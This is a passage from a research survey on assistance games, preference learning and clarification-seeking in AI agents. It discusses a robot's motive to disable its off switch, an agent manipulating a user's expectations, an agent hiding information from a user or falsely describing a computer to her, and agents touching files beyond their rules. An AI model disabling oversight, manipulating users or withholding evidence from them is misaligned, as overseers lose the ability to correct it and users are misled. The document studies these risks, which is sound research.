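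This makes the calculation circular. The value of an action to the human depends on what the robot will conclude from it. The robot's conclusion depends on how likely she would be to choose that action under each possible goal, which in turn depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the last step to find a fixed point, which is a set of values and interpretations that are consistent with each other. They model the human as noisily rational, meaning that she usually chooses the best action but sometimes makes mistakes, and large mistakes are less likely than small ones. A number β sets how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

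In one simulation, the human wants soup but the robot believes she wants salad. Salad needs spinach and soup doesn't. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that runs ordinary IRL fails to learn her goal from this, and they don't complete the soup. A pragmatic robot sees the same actions but reasons that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it changes its mind and they make the soup.

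With four recipes, and a robot that began with no idea which one she wanted, the pairs succeeded at the following rates:

| Reliability of the human | Ordinary IRL | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These figures come from matched pairs, in which a simulated human behaves as the robot's model predicts. The comparison also changes both players at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the human's teaching and how much from the robot's interpretation.

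Malik and colleagues partly separated the two by testing different combinations of human and robot. When the simulated human was pedagogic, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time, even if she was noisy. When she acted as if alone, the rate was about 70% if she was rational and 40% if she was not. Most of the benefit thus depended on her willingness to teach. In their own cooking task, the optimal plan had her prepare tomatoes if she wanted soup and wait if she wanted a sandwich. Waiting serves only to signal her goal and would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but with two cooks it need not delay the sandwich, because both can prepare bread in the next step.

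In a pilot study, Malik and colleagues found some encouraging signs that real people teach a robot in this way, but they described the study as very preliminary. There can also be several consistent sets of signals and interpretations, like the two codes in the paperclip-and-staple game. Fisac and colleagues' method finds one such set but doesn't ensure that a person has the same one in mind.

Finding a solution is slow in general because POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games where a short calculation is enough. The calculation starts with a human who acts as if alone and a robot that takes her actions at face value, then finds how a human would teach that robot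 and how a second robot should interpret that human. In games where the human and robot can each work out which action stands for which goal, these steps already give an optimal pair of strategies.

Their example involves building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human can add the next at the side or on top. The first shape needs a block at the side. The second needs both, in either order. A robot that expects her to act as if alone thinks she would certainly choose the side for the first shape and would do so half the time for the second. If it starts with a belief of 0.3 in the first shape and sees a block at the side, its posterior is:

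0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × ½) ≈ 0.46

This is below one half, so the robot completes the second shape. It also does so if she puts the block on top. A human who wants the first shape therefore can't get it, even if she is perfectly rational. The same is true whenever the robot's initial belief in the first shape is below ⅓.

A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top, since that placement is unambiguous. It therefore takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the first shape, so she can now get either one.

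Critics have objected that pragmatic robots depend heavily on whether the human intends to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not she does, pragmatic reasoning makes a robot more responsive to her actions, which gives her more control over the outcome. That is true in the block game, since each shape has an action that produces it. But if a person wants the second shape and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot, the pragmatic robot will build the wrong shape. The less responsive robot would have built the one she wanted.

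### When an uncertain robot allows itself to be switched off

Uncertainty about the goal can also give a robot a reason to accept correction. A robot that is sure of its goal has a motive to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal when switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies how this motive changes when the robot wants to benefit a human but is unsure what she wants.

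The robot is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the human, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off. The action has some value U to her, which she knows and the robot doesn't. If the robot is off, the value is 0.

Say that a kitchen robot is about to throw away an old jar from the fridge. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the jar holds leftovers she would be glad to lose, which makes the action worth 5. There is a 20% chance that it holds a sourdough starter she has kept for years, and then the action is worth −10. The expected values are:

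- If it acts at once, 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, 0.
- If it waits and she decides correctly, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.

Waiting yields 2 more than the next best option because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad for her.

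The result depends on her decision being linked to the value of the action. If a coin toss decided whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth only 1, compared with 2 for acting at once, so the robot would do better to act at once. A robot that treats being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike, has no reason to leave the off switch working.

People fall somewhere between perfect judgement and a coin toss. Suppose that she makes the wrong decision with the same probability whatever is in the jar. The gain from waiting, compared with acting at once, is then:

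| Robot's confidence that the jar holds leftovers | She never errs | She errs 10% of the time | She errs 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.38 |
| 99% | 0.10 | −0.41 | −1.16 |

The gain from waiting shrinks as the human errs more often and as the robot becomes more confident. At 80% confidence, the robot should wait unless she errs more than a third of the time. At 99%, it should act at once if she errs even about 2% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, and it loses if she might make any mistake.

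Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and they derived a formula for the gain:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with the action's value. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and her decisions depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if she made corrections at random, where a correction means overruling the robot's best guess. For a human who never errs and a robot with μ = 1, the gain is about 0.08 when σ is 1 and 0.40 when σ is 2.

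The formula also covers cases in which a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew when it had more available actions. Designers therefore can't secure deference just by making a robot as unsure as possible.

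The game also leaves out ways for the robot to learn other than from the human. If the robot could check the jar itself, it might disable the switch, look inside, and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed this as an important limitation. Their model also covers only a single decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the problem as a game in which Nature first draws the value of the action from a probability distribution and only the human learns the result. The information structure is the same as in CIRL, but the off-switch game has no coordination problem because the switch means the same thing to both players and they take turns in a fixed order.

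### Larger assistance games

For years, researchers could solve only small assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a much larger one in the video game Minecraft. A human and an assistant build a house from blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, but only the human can see the blueprint. The goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. The pair earns 1 point for each correct change to a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

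Laidlaw and colleagues built a model of how people play, held it fixed, and trained the assistant to respond to it as well as possible, rather than computing a joint plan. This turns the game into a POMDP for the assistant alone. The human doesn't have to follow a prescribed strategy, but any conventions between the human and the assistant have to come from the data about how people behave.

A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure like those in programs for chess and Go then uses these predictions to compare possible actions.

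With one simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. The best version of PPO built 7%. AssistanceZero's network did equally well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during play.

The choice of human model also affected how good the assistants were. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions with five people. Models that only maximised reward predicted these people's actions badly and built much too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes while people finished 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest to people's pace, finishing 26% in three minutes, and produced the best assistants.

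Sixteen people then built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that had learned to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it would remove other wrong blocks itself.

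The study shows that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from actions alone and be useful to real people. It is weaker evidence that assistance games are better than current training methods for chatbots. The researchers did not test a full version of RLHF, which they considered hard to apply to the game, and the imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions of expert help.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggested extending the approach to language models. Messages would serve as actions, and a second language model would play a user with a hidden task. Because the assistant would earn its reward only if it completed that task, it would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar model, called a conversational assistance game, in which a language model also plays the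 user. The reward subtracts penalties for having the user read questions and write answers, and for giving the wrong help, so a question is worthwhile only if the answer is likely to improve the result by more than the penalty for asking.

The quality of that simulated user seems to matter more than its size. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) found that training with a larger simulator produced stronger assistants if the simulator had been trained to simulate users, but brought no statistically significant improvement if it was a language model prompted to play the role. Prompting a powerful model to act like a person may therefore be a poor substitute for data about people.

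Another approach avoids the risk of guessing the goal wrong by not estimating it at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) replaces the unknown reward with empowerment, which is roughly how much influence a person's next action has over what happens. A coding assistant trained this way helps the user until she has a real decision to make, then leaves it to her. However, having more options is only a proxy for getting what she wants.

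All these methods train an assistant against a fixed model of the human. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead studied how the human and the assistant could both learn a joint plan by playing many rounds. The two players start without a shared code. In each round, the human learns what she currently wants and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the reward. The researchers compared the players' performance with that of the best fixed joint plan someone could have chosen in hindsight.

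In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the human privately computes a good joint plan from her past wants and plays her half of it. She changes the plan only rarely, which gives the assistant time to learn by trial and error which responses earn the most reward. Over many rounds, their average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best plan would have earned. The researchers proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

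The pair learns faster if they agree in advance on a code, a shared rule that translates sequences of the human's actions into policies for the assistant. To halve the remaining shortfall, they must multiply the number of rounds by about four with a code and by roughly 16 without one. In the slower version, the assistant can use a wide range of learning methods, but it has to see the reward after every round. The human still has to follow a prescribed algorithm, so the guarantee does not cover a person who changes her signals whenever she likes.

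## What behaviour and instructions leave unknown about preferences

A robot in an assistance game can use a person's behaviour to learn what she wants only if it assumes some rule for how she turns her wishes into actions, and that rule may be wrong. Instructions help, but people leave things out of them, partly because they misjudge what the robot will do.

### One behaviour, several explanations

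A person burns her toast every morning, and a robot is about to take over the job. It could explain what it has seen in at least four ways:

| What she prefers | How she decides | What the robot should make |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt toast | Chooses what she prefers | Burnt toast |
| Golden toast | Forgets the toaster while she gets dressed | Golden toast |
| Golden toast | Always chooses what she likes least | Golden toast |
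| No preference | Repeats a habit | Either |

All four explanations predict burnt toast every day, so watching for another month won't separate them. Watching her in other situations may not separate them either. If she makes golden toast on Sundays, when she has nowhere to go, forgetfulness looks more likely. But she might instead prefer burnt toast on weekdays and golden toast on Sundays.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that this problem is general. It defines a planner as any decision rule that takes a reward function and produces a policy. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. The habit in the last row is such a planner, so it fits every preference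 in the first column equally well. The theorem assumes that the robot already knows the person's policy perfectly, so more data on the person's behaviour wouldn't solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that whatever the robot does, its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the human's behaviour.

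Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three trivial explanations do very well:

- She has no preferences and follows a fixed habit.
- She prefers whatever she in fact does, and always chooses what she prefers.
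- She dislikes whatever she in fact does, and always chooses what she dislikes.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which every explanation must contain in some form. A believable explanation is probably longer because it must also describe her errors, such as when she forgets the toaster and for how long. Simplicity can't even distinguish her real preferences from their exact opposite, because reversing both the preferences and the planner leaves her behaviour the same and barely lengthens the explanation.

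Part of this argument is informal. Program length depends on the programming language, so someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable explanations are longer, and support this with evidence such as people's inconsistent judgements about what is rational. Neither point affects the theorem that any preference can fit any behaviour.

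People still often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. A robot would need some of these assumptions too. For instance, a designer could tell it that someone who scrapes the black off her toast probably didn't want it burnt.

### Ambiguities that do no harm

Even if the designer supplies the right decision rule, many reward functions may still fit the person's behaviour. Some of the differences between them don't matter. A person who values tea at 1 and coffee at 0 makes the same choices as one who values tea at 10 and coffee at 0, so a robot that confuses the two will still make tea.

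In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under various kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data. This ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the evidence gives the same result.

One harmless change, called potential shaping, is less obvious than scaling. It assigns a number Φ to each state, with Φ = 0 at the end of the task, and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

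R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose making tea takes two steps, heating the water and then brewing. Brewing earns a reward of 1 and heating earns nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the plan is worth 0.9. Now let Φ be 2 when the water is hot and 0 otherwise. Heating the water then earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and brewing earns 1 − 2 = −1, for a discounted total of 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. If she heats the water and leaves without brewing, the total is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0, the same as without Φ. The robot may believe that she loves hot water and hates brewing, but it will still choose the right plan.

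The strength of her preferences matters more. Someone who never makes a mistake shows the robot which actions are best, and that is enough for it to plan well in the same surroundings. But if the robot only sees her rank outcomes, it may choose badly when it has to take risks. Suppose she ranks strong coffee above weak coffee, and weak coffee above none. If strong coffee is worth 1 and none is worth 0, weak coffee could be worth 0.9 or 0.2. An even chance of strong coffee or none is worth 0.5, so she would prefer a certain weak coffee in the first case and the gamble in the second.

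A person's occasional mistakes can help a robot learn how strongly she prefers one option to another. A noisily rational person with a reliability of β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time if the values differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3, so the robot can estimate the difference from how often she picks each option. Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more than perfect ones, but only if the noise closely follows the assumed pattern.

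A harmless ambiguity about a person's preferences can become harmful when her environment changes. Suppose a coffee machine makes strong or weak coffee with equal probability, and a robot learns only from how often she presses the button. The robot can work out the average value of pressing it, but not which coffee she prefers. The average is ½ whether strong coffee is worth 1 and weak coffee 0, or the reverse. This ambiguity does no harm until someone replaces the machine with one that always makes strong coffee, which could be worth either 1 or 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the outcome probabilities change, evidence of this kind may place no limit on the value the robot assigns to an action. Their proof relies on rewards that can depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself. Asking her which coffee she prefers would remove the ambiguity.

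### When the robot has the wrong model of the person

These results assume that the person makes decisions the way the robot expects. When she doesn't, more evidence can make the robot more confident in a wrong conclusion about her preferences.

Imagine that the robot starts out 90% sure that the toast burner prefers golden toast. It assumes that she gets what she prefers on 80% of mornings and makes random errors on the rest. In fact, she does prefer golden toast but forgets the toaster every day. After one burnt slice, the robot calculates:

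P(prefers burnt) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

After five burnt slices, the probability is 99%. The robot has treated a regular error as if it were a series of deliberate choices.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) derives how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before a robot draws faulty conclusions about her reward function. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that the margin is small, since a very mild error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward.

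A robot can be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. The pragmatic robots described earlier assume that she is. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared them with literal robots, which assume that she simply pursues her goal. In their example, a person shows a robot where it may walk. The pavement is always allowed, but the robot doesn't know whether the grass is. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use either, while a teaching human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is off limits, both use the pavement.

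Say that the grass is fine in 80% of places, and that the robot sees the human on the pavement. The literal robot's probability that the grass is fine falls from 0.8 to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, so it still guesses that it may walk there. The pragmatic robot becomes certain that it may not. Over many places, they guess correctly at these rates:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
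| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan proved that in any common-payoff game, a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The proof makes three comparisons:

1. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a teaching human, so replacing it with a literal robot can't raise the payoff.
2. Teaching, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as acting literally does, so replacing the teaching human with a literal one can't raise the payoff either.
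3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal human, so replacing it with a pragmatic robot again can't raise the payoff.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Tiles came in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that a learner would watch them, and also earned whatever points the learner scored. Each robot had to infer from people's paths which colours were safe.

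As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The literal model described 30% of these people better than the teaching model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, which explained only part of its poor result.

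A more realistic model of people didn't improve the pragmatic robot's guesses. Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring goals. In a kitchen version of their example, a person makes tea on three mornings and coffee on six. She starts by fetching the teapot on two of the tea mornings and the grinder on four of the coffee mornings. On the other three mornings, she starts by filling the kettle. An accurate model predicts the kettle first on a third of tea mornings and a third of coffee mornings, so a robot that thinks the drinks are equally common can't tell which she wants when it sees her fill the kettle. A model that wrongly predicts the kettle first on two thirds of coffee mornings leads the robot to put the chance of coffee at two thirds, which is correct. The second model does better only because its error cancels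 the robot's mistake about how often she drinks coffee.

### Goals based on a mistaken picture of the robot

A person can state a goal instead of leaving the robot to guess it. But she chooses her words based on what she believes about the robot, and she may leave out whatever she expects it to do anyway. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) models this kind of misunderstanding. In the model, a goal is a set of facts that should be true at the end. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has a plan that achieves everything the person said but not everything she wanted.

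Their example is a person who asks a robot for tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and she wants tea made from the good leaves higher up. She also suggests a plan, which is to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. She doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can use her faulty plan as follows:

1. It simulates the plan in her picture of the robot, where climbing is possible. At the end, the tea is ready, it contains good leaves, the ladder stands by the cupboard, and the robot has used the ladder.
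2. It concludes that her true goal consists of the tea and some selection of the other three facts. That leaves 2³ = 8 possibilities.
3. It checks whether it can make all four facts true. If it could, it would do so without asking anything, because the result would include whatever she wanted. Here it can't, because it is unable to use the ladder.
4. It estimates how likely each fact is to be part of her goal.
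5. It asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers are most likely to settle whether it can satisfy her.

For step 4, the robot assumes that people don't usually make plans longer than they need to. It compares her plan with the shortest plan that, in her picture, would produce both the tea and the fact in question. If the lengths differ by d steps, the fact gets a weight proportional to e^(−βd), where β is again her reliability. Her plan has five steps. Using good leaves takes at least five, and so does using the ladder, so for each of these d = 0 and the weight is 1. Putting the ladder by the cupboard and then making tea with the nearest leaves would take only four steps, so with β = 1 the ladder's position gets a weight of about 0.37. Good leaves are therefore a likelier reason for her long plan than a wish to have the ladder by the cupboard.

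The ladder matters most in step 5. If she insists that the robot use it, no plan will satisfy her. If she doesn't care, the robot can achieve everything else on the list, so it can stop asking and make tea with the good leaves. It never needs to ask about the leaves, since using them does no harm even if she has no preference.

In general, the robot stops asking when it has a plan that covers every fact she has confirmed and every fact it hasn't asked about, or when she confirms something it can't achieve. With only the four facts above, it would ask at most three questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan must have tested a version of the example with more facts, because in ten runs the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average and 8 at most.

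The form of the question also matters. Mechergui and Sreedharan's robot asks about particular facts, such as whether she would mind if it made the tea without water. A general question like "Is tea all you want?" won't help, because she would never think to specify that the tea should contain water.

The algorithm was tested on 25 standard planning problems with simulated humans who didn't know about some of the robot's limitations. In 13 of the problems, the robot found a suitable plan without asking anything. The algorithm saved much less effort in a block-stacking task, where the robot asked about most of the possible facts, averaging 7.3 out of 8 in one problem.

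The method requires the robot to know exactly what the person believes about it. If she expected it to use steps but the robot thought she expected a ladder, it would begin with the wrong list of facts. The method also requires correct answers to the robot's questions. In an earlier version of the paper, Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) assumed that people care only about the outcome of a plan. They added that a designer could include a requirement about how the outcome is reached by recording it as a fact in the final state, such as "the robot stayed off the counter".

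A person's understanding of an agent may be especially unreliable if the agent uses a large language model. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* that such systems can do many tasks but do some much better than others, and that their results vary with the wording of a request and between attempts. The agent can also misunderstand the user. If someone asks it to fix a software bug, it may not realise that the new code has to work with older versions of the program.

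### Goals and expectations that change during the task

CIRL assumes a fixed goal, but people's expectations change as they work with an agent, and their goals may too. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding these changes to the model. The state then consists of the task's visible progress and the person's hidden internal state, including her trust, expectations and satisfaction. The agent's actions affect both. It earns separate rewards for progress and her satisfaction, so it has to balance the two. For example, it might work more slowly for a while to regain her trust.

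This gives the agent an incentive it doesn't have when the goal is fixed. Suppose her satisfaction equals the quality of her tea minus the quality she expected. If both start at 5, the agent can gain one point either by making tea of quality 6 or by convincing her to expect only a 4. Tsoi and colleagues call this danger influential inseparability, meaning that an agent able to influence people for the better can use the same ability to manipulate them. They argue that agents influence people whether or not designers include this in the model, and that including it would let designers add safeguards, such as a limit on how fast an agent may change a person's trust. They leave developing these safeguards to future work.

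Their evidence is still slight. In a preliminary study, students steered a robot under instructions to make it look either competent or incompetent. Observers who didn't know the instructions gave ratings that matched them fairly well (a correlation of 0.69). The result supports the claim that an agent's behaviour changes what people think of it, but it doesn't show that people's goals change, or that an agent could tell a new goal from a passing mood.

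### Whether language-model agents ask about what is missing

Language-model agents can ask people in ordinary words what they want. Several studies from 2026 test whether agents do so when a request is incomplete, and how much the answers help.

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could already do and removed details from the instructions. For instance, a request for "the top customers" omits whether to rank them by revenue or by number of orders. The full set has 285 incomplete requests from three collections of tasks in office work, programming and the use of software tools. The percentages below show how many of the tool-use requests succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and the arrows show the change when the agent could ask a simulated user questions.

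| Model | Full request | One detail missing | Two details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 → 73.7 | 38.7 → 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 → 71.1 | 43.5 → 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 → 68.4 | 40.3 → 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 → 76.3 | 35.5 → 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 → 63.2 | 38.7 → 66.1 |

Asking questions helped every model, but none matched its score on full requests. The three scores of 100 partly reflect the design, because the researchers kept only tasks that these three models had solved at least once. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.2 tended to ask too many questions and the Gemini models too few. Newer models have since superseded those in the table, so the scores do not show what current agents can do.

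*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models: two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3. The researchers ran each model in four harnesses, which are programs that supply a model with information and carry out its actions. They made the goal, context or constraints of 48 tasks ambiguous or missing, and did 20,160 runs in total. They scored finishing the task separately from keeping to its rules.

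Agents completed the task 57.2 percentage points less often when the goal was unclear. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points. Much of that fall comes from rules that nobody had told the agent, rather than from disobedience. Still, a user could receive finished work and not notice that the agent had looked at files it should have left alone.

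The agents in this study could ask questions, but nobody answered them. To estimate how well the agents would have done with answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the full request. For example, if an agent succeeds in 20% of runs, asks a question and fails in another 40%, and succeeds 75% of the time when given the full request, its estimated success rate is 20% + 0.4 × 75% = 50%. This assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

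The estimates suggest that answers would let agents complete much of the unfinished work but would prevent few of the broken rules. One likely reason is that an agent that knows what to produce can carry on without noticing that a rule is missing. The two studies' results also seem to conflict on whether vague information is worse than none. Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" could be especially harmful because agents often made a confident wrong guess, whereas a complete gap might prompt a question. Huang and colleagues found lower success when information was missing entirely. But their agents received no answers, and when the researchers estimated the effect of answers, success was higher for missing goals than for ambiguous ones.

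An agent can ask too many questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask clarifying questions about programming tasks before work begins. It matched GPT-5, a model from 2025, with a success rate of 36.8%, while asking an average of 3.0 questions to GPT-5's 5.1. Beyond a certain point, extra questions often did not help or made the results worse, because they added irrelevant information.

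Simulated users make these tests easier than real conversations. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the original request and answers only questions about the parts the researchers removed. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives the entire original goal as soon as it asks for clarification about an incomplete one, so the test measures whether it notices the gap rather than whether it can find the right question. A real user may not have decided what she wants, may change her mind when she sees the first result, or may get tired of being interrupted. Pu and colleagues count the questions and measure how much each one improves the results, but they leave weighing that gain against the burden of interruption to future work. And because an agent can carry out the original requests in these tests, the simulated user never suggests an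 impossible plan like the tea drinker's plan with the ladder.

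## What happens when actions and evidence are hidden

In CIRL, both players see the state of the world and each other's actions, and only the human's goal is hidden. But many agents take actions their users don't see. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands while its user sees only a short summary, and she may know things about her own computer that the agent can't look up. Each then has to act on part of the evidence, and the actions of one can change what the other sees.

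### Assistance games with a hidden state

A partially observable assistance game extends CIRL by giving the human and the agent separate observations after each step. The probabilities of these observations depend on the new state and both players' latest actions. Each player's policy can use only that player's own past observations and actions. As in CIRL, both players receive the human's reward, but only the human knows θ.

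Hiding actions and evidence removes the simplification that made CIRL manageable. Either the human or the agent may now learn private facts at any step, so finding the best joint plan is in general as hard as the two-party planning problem of Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent that shares the human's payoff would ever have a reason to reduce what she can see. They say that an action interferes with her observations if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give her more information. "More information" here means that she could produce the poorer observation from the richer one by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse.

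They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can allow for the interference. The interference leaves her less certain, but her probabilities remain calibrated, so things she thinks are 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

Often the agent has no reason to interfere. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an agent installs CUDA, software that lets programs run on Nvidia's graphics processors, on a machine that keeps no log. The installation succeeds half of the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −½ on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the agent turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and averages ½. The best agent therefore turns logging on, even though the log shows her when it fails. Emmons and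 colleagues proved that if the agent knows nothing that the human doesn't, some best joint plan involves no interference.

### Three reasons to interfere

An agent may interfere with what a user sees because it has no other way to tell her something it knows. Suppose she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Four are available, but only one works with the other software on her machine, and only the agent knows which. If it shows her all four, she picks the right one a quarter of the time. If it deletes the other three, she always picks the right one, even if she doesn't know that the agent edited the list.

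The problem arises because the agent has a fact that the user needs and can pass it on only by changing what she sees. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the agent can also send her messages covering everything it has observed, at least one of the best joint plans involves no interference. They doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

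They also proved that every partially observable assistance game has at least one best joint plan that is free of interference, if one judges the agent's whole policy instead of its single actions. If the human knows that the agent deletes exactly the versions that won't work, for example, she learns more from the short list than from the long one. Without that knowledge, the deletions look like a loss of information.

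The agent may also interfere to find out what the human wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job, and the agent will later choose one for her. Getting the right kind of computer, built for work on either graphics processors or ordinary processors, is worth 10 to her, and getting her preferred brand of ordinary processor is worth 1. Both computers are the ordinary kind, so if the agent describes them accurately, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. If the agent falsely describes one as a graphics machine, her choice reveals which kind she prefers. She loses ½ on average because she gets the wrong brand half the time, but the agent's later choice is worth a certain 10 to her instead of 5 on average from a guess.

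She could reveal her preference without any false label by picking the first computer if she likes graphics machines and the second if she doesn't. But this requires a convention that a person who simply picks the computer she likes better won't follow. Letting the agent send messages doesn't help, because she has the information the agent lacks. Emmons and colleagues proved that the agent's reason to interfere disappears if both can send messages. The agent could ask her what she prefers, though they note that asking before every decision would be tiresome.

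The remaining reason is human error, which can arise even if neither side has private information. Suppose the user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The agent can show her the full manual page, which gives both values, or a summary that identifies only the better setting. She is noisily rational, with reliability β = 1.

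| What she reads | Value she expects from the better setting | Chance that she picks it | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Full page, when little is at stake | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full page, when much is at stake | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

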